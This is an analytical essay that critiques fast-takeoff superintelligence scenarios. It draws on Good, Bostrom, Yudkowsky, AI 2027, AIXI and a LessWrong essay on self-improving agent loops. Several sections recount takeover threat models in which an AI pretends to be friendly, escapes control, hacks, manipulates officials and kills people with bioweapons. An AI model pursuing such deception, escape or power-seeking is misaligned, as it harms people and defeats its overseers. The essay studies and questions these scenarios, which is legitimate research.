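# Critiques of the assumption that a fast-takeoff superintelligence could do almost anything

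## What the scenarios claim and what they assume

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Much of the writing about such a system tells the same basic story. A machine becomes far cleverer than any person in a very short time. Somebody gives it a simple request, such as to make paperclips or cure cancer, and it carries out the request by means that nobody could have used or even foreseen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the whole earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. In his hopeful version, the same powers end disease and poverty.

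Both versions assume that enough intelligence makes a system superhumanly effective at any open-ended task. Critics have challenged this assumption on several grounds, and some of them also think that advanced AI is dangerous. To judge their objections, readers need to know exactly what the stories claim, which is hard to work out because a vivid story can combine several claims in one image.

### Where the pattern comes from

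Stories about granted wishes are much older than computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, the god Dionysus grants the wish, and Midas's bread turns to gold too. Science fiction later put machines in the god's role. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots built to guard people from harm end up forbidding them almost every activity. Bostrom draws the old moral when he warns that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. A story can assume the power to grant wishes, but anyone arguing about real machines has to give a reason to expect that power. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the reason that most later writers start from.

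Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, suggested that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The full argument appeared in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later authors usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good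 opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's prediction that one would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

Good's argument is only a few sentences long and leaves much open. He compared his machine with any single person, but teams and whole industries design computers, so a machine could outdo every individual engineer without outdoing the profession. He also didn't say how fast the process would go. In the most recent careful treatment, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Good left implicit the idea that the design step can repeat, with each system building the next. Ord uses the term recursive self-improvement for any such loop, including loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Good also gave no argument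 that a machine that designs better machines would make all further human invention unnecessary. People could hand a problem over to such a machine, but it might not solve it.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expanded Good's paragraph into a much more careful argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs that argument as a chain of premises. People will probably build a superintelligence within decades to centuries. Some superintelligent agent will then probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a position in which no power on earth could stop it from doing as it pleased. It will use that position to take most of the reachable resources of the universe, and will probably use them in ways that conflict with human values. The assumption about ability matters most in the step from superintelligence to decisive strategic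 advantage.

### The vocabulary

A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to about a year or two, too quick for society to adjust. Bostrom defined the term more narrowly in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

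*Set Sail For Fail?* (Ricón, 2022) accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but tries to argue for this without the science fiction. It defines an *agent* as a system that interacts with the world, observes what its actions did, and acts on that feedback. It contrasts agents with oracles, which answer a question and do nothing more. The paperclip story needs an agent, because an oracle would only provide a plan, and people would still have to decide whether to carry it out.

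An *open-ended task* has no fixed list of allowed moves and no quick, agreed test of success. Running a company and curing cancer are open-ended, but chess is not. Nobody can list in advance all the experiments, purchases and negotiations that might help cure cancer, and it can take years to learn whether a treatment worked.

*Optimisation power* is the easiest of these terms to misread, because two influential writers use it for different things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it for a process's ability to hit a small target among all possible outcomes, and he measures the target's smallness in bits. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky 2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Almost every way of arranging its atoms produces something that isn't a vehicle, so whoever builds a working car has hit a minute target. Bostrom, in the 2014 book, uses the term for the effort that goes into making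 an AI system more intelligent, and contrasts it with "recalcitrance", the difficulty of getting improvement from that effort. A laboratory could therefore apply an enormous amount of optimisation power in Bostrom's sense and end up with a system that has little of it in Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky's sense also risks being circular. One infers the power from the outcome, so saying that a machine has vast optimisation power already implies that it gets what it aims at, and cannot also be the reason for expecting it to. The measure also does not show how much of the result came from the mind alone. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the same person could hit very different targets growing up in the early 1900s or today, because of the knowledge and the economy around them. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and gave this as one reason he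 speaks of optimisation "processes". He reserves the word "intelligence" for something more specific, which *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from the same year, defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

### Speed, breadth and potency

The scenarios combine a claim about speed (capability rises fast), a claim about breadth (it rises at every kind of task), and a claim about potency (enough of it can bring about almost any outcome).

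Bostrom's 2003 paper makes all three claims, about breadth, speed and potency, and supports each differently. Breadth is part of his definition of a superintelligence, which has to be much better than the most capable people at nearly everything, from scientific invention to dealing with others and judging wisely. A reader who accepts this definition for the sake of argument has not thereby accepted the other two claims. Bostrom bases speed on a judgement that getting from present machines to human-level AI looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stretch may take "days rather than years". He bases potency on the machine's superior planning and the technologies it could develop, and writes that it could quite possibly "bring about almost any possible outcome" and thwart any attempt to stop it. He hedges the claims about speed and potency, and describes the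 paper as a cartoonish sketch.

A takeoff can be fast without making AI better at everything. Ord observes that many recent models of recursive self-improvement describe an AI that does research about as well as a human and then rapidly becomes cheaper to run. The amount of research labour rises sharply, but no individual system in the model becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, as distinct from an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the same labour could also go into making the systems more intelligent. Even then, a system could become much better at designing AI while barely improving at calming an angry customer.

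*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* presses this last point against Bostrom. The essay finds three meanings of "intelligence" in his book: the ability to do most or all of what human minds can do, a single measurable quantity of mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction and planning. A runaway rise makes the most sense if intelligence is a single quantity that feeds its own growth. But a machine that can hack, persuade, invent and trade needs the full range of human abilities, which may not depend on any single quantity. The essay concludes that no one meaning supports both the quick takeoff and the full set of skills. One commenter replied that a system could improve itself along several dimensions at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all of human reasoning. That reply seems fair, but the essay still shows that inferring broad abilities from a fast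 takeoff requires a further premise about how abilities are related. It does not show that this premise is false, and it admits that its ratings of what is likely under each meaning are vague and subjective.

In a slow takeoff, a machine outclasses people at everything, but only after several decades. By then people have lived with its slightly weaker predecessors, passed laws about them and used them to build defences. This rules out the scenario in most of the stories, in which a lone machine surprises an unprepared world.

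The potency claim can be false even if the other two are true, because intelligence has little effect on some outcomes. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* ranked games by how much intelligence affects the result, from fair roulette, where it has no effect, through blackjack, where it has a slight one, to chess and Go. Where curing a disease or moving a market falls on that scale is a question of fact. What an AI can do also depends on its surroundings. Ricón remarks that an advanced AI, in practice a small datacentre, could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and that it might be severely constrained in seventeenth-century London as well.

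Conversely, a machine might be immensely powerful without having broad abilities or arriving suddenly. Suppose a century of gradual work produced a system that excelled only at inventing weapons and planning their use. It might be unable to write a decent poem and still be able to force almost any outcome on the world.

Some well-known disagreements look different once breadth is separated from potency. Ricón quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that talk of general intelligence is either circular or mystical, a belief in an "omniscient, omnipotent, and clairvoyant power to solve any problem". Ricón answers that generality only means being able to attain whatever goals the system is given, and that humans plainly have more of it than monkeys. This works as a defence of breadth but does not address potency, since a system can be better than another at a task and still be bad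 at it. Humans, for example, are better than monkeys at forecasting the weather a year ahead but still cannot do it.

Defenders of the scenarios do offer ways to link one claim to another. *Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's summary of a later chapter in Bostrom's book, mentions that an AI with narrow skills might use them to acquire others. For example, an AI that is good at AI research might give itself social skills. Speed would also add to potency, because slower opponents are weaker. Each of these links is a substantive claim that needs its own evidence.

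### One request, taken apart

A competent assistant asked to "get me as many paperclips as possible by tomorrow" would call suppliers and have some boxes delivered by morning. The machine in the story takes "as many as possible" literally, and to carry out the request it needs abilities much like the "superpowers" Bostrom lists in his 2014 book, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research.

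The superintelligence has to plan, because shops hold limited stock. Making more paperclips takes more steel wire, more machines to bend it and more money, all arranged in an order that finishes before the deadline. A superintelligence would, by definition, plan better than people do. But the scenario also assumes that a good enough plan exists, and there may not be one that works in a single night.

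The superintelligence has to predict how suppliers, banks, competitors and the police will react. The scenarios assume either that its forecasts can be accurate enough for a long sequence of steps to work once other people respond, or that it can repair the plan quickly each time a forecast fails.

The superintelligence has to persuade people to do things like release steel or open a factory at midnight without asking too many questions. Bostrom suggests that even a machine on an isolated computer, with only a text interface, might talk its handlers into letting it out. As preliminary evidence, he cites Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, a role-play in which a human played the machine. Ricón quotes a far stronger version from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a superintelligence finds a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it. The scenarios assume something between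 the two, that a message exists that would work on nearly every person who stands in the way, and that the machine can find it in time.

The superintelligence has to break into computers, move money and run equipment that belongs to others. Intrusions do happen, but the scenarios assume that this one reaches every system that matters, that the useful equipment is online, and that nobody notices and cuts the power before morning.

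Up to this point in the scenario, the machine can produce overnight only what existing factories can make from existing steel. To go further it has to invent something, usually molecular manufacturing, which means building objects atom by atom. Bostrom lists this among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly. The scenario assumes that the design works more or less the first time, with thought replacing years of trial and error.

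Finally, the machine has to manufacture things. Ricón quotes a route Yudkowsky proposed in 2022, in which the machine emails DNA sequences to firms that send back proteins, gets an unsuspecting person to mix them in a beaker, and so obtains a tiny factory that builds the next one. The deliveries alone would probably take too long to meet the scenario's deadline of tomorrow.

The definition of superintelligence supports less of the scenario than it appears to. By definition, the machine outperforms people at the mental parts of the work, but the scenario requires it to be good enough to succeed by tomorrow. The definition also implies nothing about steel, couriers or chemical reactions. Without the deadline, the machine would have time to run experiments and build factories, which would help it a great deal, but people would also have time to notice and respond.

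A defender of the story can fairly object that the machine is not limited to this list. If persuasion fails, it can try theft, and if both fail, it can try something no human has thought of. Yudkowsky points out in *Optimization* that it is much easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. Ricón thinks this reasoning may explain why there are so few worked-out scenarios, since there is little point in asking which way the machine will find if it always finds one. But confidence in Deep Blue comes from chess's fixed rules and a long record of games, and since there is no such record for making unlimited paperclips, confidence that a machine could do it needs another basis.

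### Ability and motive

Why a machine would want to fill the world with paperclips is a separate question. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, argues that a system's intelligence puts almost no restriction on what its final goal could be. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* disputes this for a machine with the full range of human abilities, arguing that such a machine could also reflect on its goals and would be unlikely to go on thinking that only paperclips were worth pursuing. Whichever view is right, the question of ability remains. A machine's devotion to curing cancer, for example, would not make it any easier to find treatments that work.

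A machine that could manipulate bankers and outguess the police would also understand what a person means by asking for paperclips, so the literal-minded genie of old tales is a misleading model in one respect. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom even proposes that people enlist a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind their requests. If the machine still buries them in paperclips, the fault lies in its goal rather than its comprehension. This is also why writers on the subject tend to dismiss evil movie robots. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* locates the danger in a machine that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, attributed the danger to indifference, since humans need scarce resources to survive and a machine may have other uses for them.

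Motive does affect ability in one way. In the 2012 paper Bostrom also argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things are useful for almost any purpose. Money, computers and freedom from interference are obvious candidates. Other things being equal, a machine that works to acquire them will end up able to do more than an equally intelligent machine that does not. This is a reason to expect a machine to try to acquire them, but how far it would get depends on the same planning, persuading and manufacturing as making the paperclips.

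## The case that a superintelligence would succeed at almost anything

The writers who expect most from a superintelligence claim that a mind far better than ours at finding plans would find one that works, and that people can know this beforehand without knowing the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out most of the reasoning in blog posts from 2008. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave a longer and more cautious version, warning in the preface that many of the book's points are "probably wrong". Two publications from 2025 turned the reasoning into detailed stories: the AI 2027 scenario, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

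### Optimisation in bits

To measure optimisation power in Yudkowsky's sense, one lists every outcome that could have occurred and ranks them by how much the process in question prefers them. One then counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it actually got, and divides by the total. This share is the chance that a random draw would have done as well or better. Expressed in bits:

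optimisation power = log₂ (1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Getting the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes takes 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Getting any outcome in the top half takes 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough, so the 20 bits in *Optimization*'s example correspond to about one outcome in a million.

A short request can take many bits to fulfill. "Unlock this computer" is three words long, but if the password is a random string of 20 characters, each drawn from a set of 64 symbols, only one string in 2¹²⁰ works, and typing the right one takes 120 bits. The number of bits depends on the fraction of possible actions that would achieve the goal, not on the length of the request. "Cure this cancer" is similar, since nearly everything one could do to a patient would fail to cure the cancer.

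On this view, a wish seems to need magic when it demands more bits than any person or institution can supply, and a stronger optimiser could grant it. The optimiser might also use methods that people have never considered. In a comment under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gives the example of drilling miles underground for geothermal energy to light a house. The drillers have the same goal as ancient candle-makers, but they achieve it using parts of physics that no candle-maker suspected.

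The number of bits depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the computer's owner picked the password from a list of 1,024 common ones, finding it takes 10 bits instead of 120. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the baseline as a "default distribution", the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Nobody knows that distribution for curing cancer. Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that nobody will be able to calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

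The measure also leaves out how the process reached the target. A thief who reads the password off a note stuck to the screen scores the same 120 bits as a mathematician who breaks the encryption. The economist Robin Hanson commented that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky had already suggested judging a system's intelligence by its optimisation power divided by the resources it used. Another commenter observed that without that division, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

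A machine making a trillion guesses a second would need more than 10¹⁶ years to try every possible password. A cleverer machine could look for a shortcut, such as the note on the screen or a flaw in the software, but it would also fail if the computer had no such weakness. The case for near-unlimited ability depends on there usually being a shortcut, and counting the bits that a request demands does not show whether one exists.

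### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives a reason to expect success even when nobody can foresee the method. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays chess against a weaker grandmaster. A spectator who plays badly can't predict either player's moves. The spectator can only guess the best move in each position, which gives the same guess for both players. But the spectator can still predict that Kasparov will win, because believing that he is the better player means assigning more probability to final positions in which he has won.

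In the essay's second example, which has no opponent, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't tell at any junction which way the friend will turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He says this confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city.

In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, one reader objected that coins show the same pattern. A single fair toss is unpredictable, but a long run of tosses will predictably come out near half heads, even though a coin is not an intelligent optimiser. The reader is right that an unpredictable path to a predictable end doesn't by itself indicate intelligence.

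Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety ideas, uses a thought experiment to show how predicting a player's moves differs from predicting the result. A spectator assigns probabilities to each move that the chess computer Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations of both players for any single move, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strong idea that the spectator missed, while one from RandomBlue suggests a blunder. The move probabilities don't determine the expected result in the way that the probabilities of single coin tosses determine the expected number of heads, because the spectator also knows that Deep Blue selects its moves for their effect on the result.

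Defenders usually give this reasoning when asked how exactly a superintelligence would succeed. Anyone who could predict the machine's moves could play as well as the machine, so no human could list them for a sceptic, even if the machine were certain to win. Defenders therefore do not have to describe a plan, but they still have to give reasons to think that the machine is as likely to succeed at its task as Kasparov is to beat a weaker player.

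### Settings without fixed rules

Arbital adds that the reasoning may fail in a very simple and closed setting. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer on the same idea, gives noughts and crosses as an example. A careful child can already play the game perfectly, so there is no undiscovered strategy that a superintelligence could use to beat the child.

Defenders think the complexity and openness of real life strengthen their case. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways a player could win a real game of chess against a person, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee, swapping pieces while nobody is looking, or drugging the opponent's drink. Without the rules, a player has more options, and a better planner can make better use of them.

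Extra options make the machine's methods harder to foresee, but they may not make its success more likely. According to *What is Vinge's principle?*, a domain is "rich" if people can't find the best strategies in it, or if they don't understand its workings well enough to set firm limits on what is achievable. Geopolitics is the example of the second kind. But failing to prove a limit doesn't show that there is none. Surprising strategies are also weak evidence of general superiority. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI less competent than people overall might still come up with strategies they would never think of, simply by searching where they have trouble looking.

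The chess argument applies best to conflicts between a machine and people, such as an attempted takeover. Kasparov only has to play better than his opponent, and the rules guarantee that a win is possible for somebody. Most of the wishes in the stories are not contests. A machine could be better than every medical researcher alive and still not find a cure within the year, because outperforming other researchers doesn't cure the disease, and nothing guarantees that a cure is possible. The argument therefore gives much less support to the idea that a superintelligence could cure anything or build anything on request.

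The starting position matters even in a conflict. LeelaPieceOdds is a chess engine designed to beat humans despite starting the game without one or more of its pieces. Engines like this show that skill can make up for a good deal of missing material. This is relevant because a newly built AI would begin with no army, factories or legal right to own anything. A large enough deficit still decides the game, however, because even a perfect player cannot checkmate with only a king.

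The airport example also depends on facts about the world. By definition, a superintelligence would plan better than the friend at the wheel, but it would not necessarily know the city better. Yudkowsky has argued, however, that such a mind would need very little information and could work out much of physics from a few frames of video. The passenger also assumes that a road to the airport exists and that there is enough time to drive there before the flight leaves. These assumptions are safe for airports, but nobody knows whether their equivalents hold for reversing ageing or predicting next year's elections.

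### Chimpanzees, copies and speed

If relative skill decides a conflict, the outcome depends on how far ahead a machine could get and how much power that lead would bring. Proponents usually cite a comparison between humans and other apes. Bostrom writes that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but people owe their dominant position to somewhat cleverer brains. In his view, relatively minor changes in brain size and organisation since our last common ancestor with the great apes led to a great leap in ability. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and ours might come to depend on a machine in the same way. The comparison also suggests why people would fail to see a defeat coming. A chimpanzee worried about humans would presumably think of their teeth and fists, because nothing in its experience would suggest a rifle.

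*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks this argument picks out the one convenient step in a long history. Brains grew far more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and us to be like the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant is much cleverer than a mouse but does not run the world.

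Bostrom's own figures raise a second difficulty. In early human prehistory, he writes, it took on the order of a million years for the economy to grow enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and today it takes about ninety minutes. Brains cannot have changed much since 5000 BC, so most of the acceleration since then must have other causes. Bostrom acknowledges this when he describes the advantage as compounding over generations. One member of the reading group went further and called the capabilities of people 20,000 years ago closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours. Another replied that those people had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both observations seem right. The comparison provides one case in which a gain in intelligence led to enormous power, but only after a very long delay.

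Defenders expect a machine to shorten the delay because it would not have to learn and reproduce as humans do. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a mind like ours that runs much faster, a large number of minds that work together, and a mind that thinks better. Computers are well suited to the first two. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor ticks billions of times a second. The comparison is loose, since a brain runs billions of neurons at once, but it is some reason to think a machine could be faster. Training a human expert takes decades and produces one expert, whereas training an AI system produces a file that its owner can run on as many machines as are available, and each copy starts with everything the original learned.

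In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company is running 300,000 copies of its best system at about fifty times human speed by September 2027, so each copy does roughly a year of work each week. Their raw labour equals that of about 15 million researchers working at human speed. The effective figure would be lower, because many copies would spend their time waiting for the same experiments to finish.

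A machine could also draw on more experience than any person. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to sceptics by the AI Futures Project, notes that ChatGPT takes part in a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently a system would have to learn to extract useful social knowledge from all of them. Present systems need far more examples than people do, but the AI Futures Project sees no reason why that should remain so, or why any ability should stop improving at the human level.

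*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so calling a machine "far above" humans has no clear meaning. In the same reply, AI Futures Project grants that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but argues that Mozart was plainly smarter than a tree shrew and that anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. That seems a good answer to the claim that the comparison is meaningless. It doesn't establish that a machine will end up as far above us as Mozart was above the shrew, or what the machine could do with that lead.

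### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's sixth chapter tries to connect ability with power over the world. It lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises as follows.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
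| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Building military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Being better than the best human hacker is therefore not enough for a hacking superpower, because the system still faces the whole computer security industry. The usual definition of superintelligence compares a machine with the best individuals, so meeting it doesn't guarantee any of Bostrom's six superpowers. Speed and copying might close this gap by turning one excellent hacker into a million.

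Bostrom argues that a single superpower might be enough to begin with, because a machine could use one skill to acquire others. Intelligence amplification is the most direct route. A comment in *Superintelligence 8* adds that a machine with superhuman persuasion could get human AI researchers to help it.

Persuasion leads to the other superpowers only indirectly. A machine that can only persuade might recruit the best hackers in the world, but their help would fall well short of a superpower by Bostrom's standard. To acquire a hacking superpower, it would have to persuade people to build it a better AI. Money has the same limit, because it buys human skill or machine skill that somebody has already developed. So it seems that nearly every route from one superpower to all six depends on AI research, and that the claim that one superpower leads to the rest is only as strong as the case for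 rapid self-improvement.

In the same chapter, Bostrom also asks how capable an agent would have to be to colonise much of the reachable universe, if it were patient, careful about risks to its own survival, and free of internal conflict and opponents. He concludes that the threshold appears to be low, and that human intelligence is already enough. This conclusion depends on unlimited time and a lack of opposition rather than on superintelligence, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has opponents and a deadline.

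### Two takeover stories

Bostrom's outline of a takeover has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes steadily more useful in improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion. Third, it prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly, and escaping from control if it needs to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps by first killing people so that they can't resist. The two publications from 2025 add companies, dates and methods to this outline.

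In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. One of them, Agent-4, has goals that its makers did not intend, and it designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve those goals. The story has two endings. In one, fear of falling behind China keeps the project going. Agent-5 is so useful that the government comes to trust it, and American and Chinese leaders let their AI systems build a vast robot economy. In 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and people survive. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes their survival partly to a "mediocre control system" that buys time.

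In the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, a company called Galvanic trains a system named Sable. Copies of Sable escape onto outside computers, acquire money and start influencing people who don't know what they are dealing with. Sable later causes a plague that leaves survivors with cancer. People need treatments and labour, so they give AI systems more and more computing power and physical work. Sable finds a safe way to make itself much more intelligent only towards the end of the story, after which it develops molecular machines and no longer needs humans. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration and do not expect events to follow it. As with the chess player, they are more confident of the result than of any particular step.

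Both stories are more modest than the overnight paperclip factory. The machines take years, and for most of that time they rely on existing resources such as software, money, laboratories and willing helpers. People build the factories for them. This fits AI Futures Project's view that the most important adopters will be the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. An AI that they put in charge would not need to break in. AI Futures Project also thinks a superintelligence inside a company could help remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

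A story can show that a series of steps fits together, but not that the steps are likely. Both plots depend on people missing the warning signs or carrying on despite them, and the writers control what people do. The defender's reply that a blocked machine would try another route works only if the routes are independent, and in these two plots they have a good deal in common. Both machines need large amounts of computing power, which humans must keep supplying until a late stage.

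### Strong search without an agent

Agent-4 and Sable both want things. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay from the online forum LessWrong, argues that building a system that wants nothing would not avoid the danger, because the danger comes from skill at producing good solutions to general problems. The essay calls this skill "optimality", and treats an agent as just one of the things that a good solution might contain.

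The essay uses a deliberately tame example, an imaginary system that only predicts text. The system has better intuition than any human, but it has no goals, no memory between queries, and no information about the date or the hardware it runs on. It can't think coherently for more than the equivalent of about ten seconds. When a user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it outputs a short program. When run, the program queries the same model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

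The model gives this answer because its training made it good at answering questions, not because it has a hidden motive, and trying many ideas at once is a good answer to this question. The program is still a simple agent, since it has a goal and acts on the world to reach it. In the essay, the user reads the code and sensibly decides not to run it.

The essay then describes what could have happened otherwise. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen annoying orders. Or one query might have detected that the attempts were badly coordinated and written code to coordinate them. In that last case, later queries add error handling and then a shared database, and one branch becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The result is a self-improving system built around a model that is no smarter than it was at the start. The essay compares this system to a civilisation,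 which can do far more than any one of its members.

The essay argues that forbidding the program does not solve the problem, because sufficiently good answers to harmless questions still bring dangerous things within reach. If the user tells the model not to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the best factory uses self-replicating nanotechnology, which someone could turn against the whole world with a single string of bits. If the user settles for improvements to ordinary technology, computers get better, which makes it easier for somebody else to build a dangerous AI.

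Programs that call a language model repeatedly and run the code it writes are now ordinary products, so the first half of the story needs little defence. The second half requires ten-second bursts of thought, joined by unchecked code, to grow into something far more capable than the model itself. The essay acknowledges that code accumulates errors and that much has to go right. It also assumes that the best answer to a question about paperclips is an extreme one. That is plausible only if extreme answers exist and the model can find them, so the essay is not independent evidence that such answers exist.

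One commenter on the 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected that agency and optimisation power are not independent under any reasonable definitions. A separate essay, *Agents are dangerous*, argues that agency matters because an agent that can search for ways to reach any goal is limited only by its model of the world, and can also set out to acquire more optimisation power. The 2022 essay agrees that it is easier to refrain from optimising the wrong things without an agent, and the user it describes avoids disaster by reading a few lines of code and closing the window.

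## The objection that no real system is an optimal agent

Much of the theory of superintelligence describes an idealized optimal agent, which always takes the action with the best expected result for its goal, however much computation that takes. Real systems are bounded agents, with limited time, memory, data and computing power. Some critics think that fast-takeoff stories draw conclusions about the optimal agent and then apply them to a machine that somebody might build. This objection doesn't affect conclusions that would hold for any system that was merely better than people.

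### AIXI

The best-developed account of an optimal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action a, and its environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible by a final step m. At step k it takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

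The round brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and q is a program. The last sum covers every program that would output exactly these observations and rewards given the agent's actions. Each such program is a hypothesis about how the world works, and the sum excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses count for more.

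The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. The alternating "max" and "Σ" cover the remaining steps. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max assumes the agent will then choose its best available action. The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest resulting average. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents AIXI as a union of two older ideas, maximising expected reward and Ray Solomonoff's method of weighting hypotheses by their simplicity.

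To illustrate the formula, suppose that only two programs fit everything the agent has seen. In both, a left lever gives a reward of 1 each time. A right lever gives nothing in the shorter program and 3 in the other. The second program is two bits longer, so it gets a quarter of the first one's weight, and the agent assigns a 20% chance to the right lever giving a reward. With one pull remaining, the expected reward is 1 from the left lever and 0.6 from the right, so the agent pulls left. With three pulls remaining, pulling left each time yields 3. Trying the right lever first yields 9 if it gives a reward, and 2 if it doesn't, because the agent then goes back to the left. The average is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, so the agent tries the right lever, despite an 80% chance of ending up with 2 instead of 3.

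AIXI is therefore optimal on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. In a single environment, another agent may well do better. The guarantee also depends on the weights, and if they are bad enough, an agent that reasons flawlessly can be useless. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that makes the agent nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary routine will bring it zero reward forever. The agent never departs from the routine, so it never discovers its mistake.

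Nobody can run AIXI, because the last sum covers infinitely many programs and no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). A program that has run for a year without output may be about to print the matching observation, or it may run forever. Running more programs for longer approximates the sum, but we never learn how much weight is still missing. For this reason, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm.

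*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) mentions a computable variant that limits the programs' length and running time. Simply searching through the programs would still be hopeless in practice. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, and a machine that tested a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all.

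### What carries over to bounded agents

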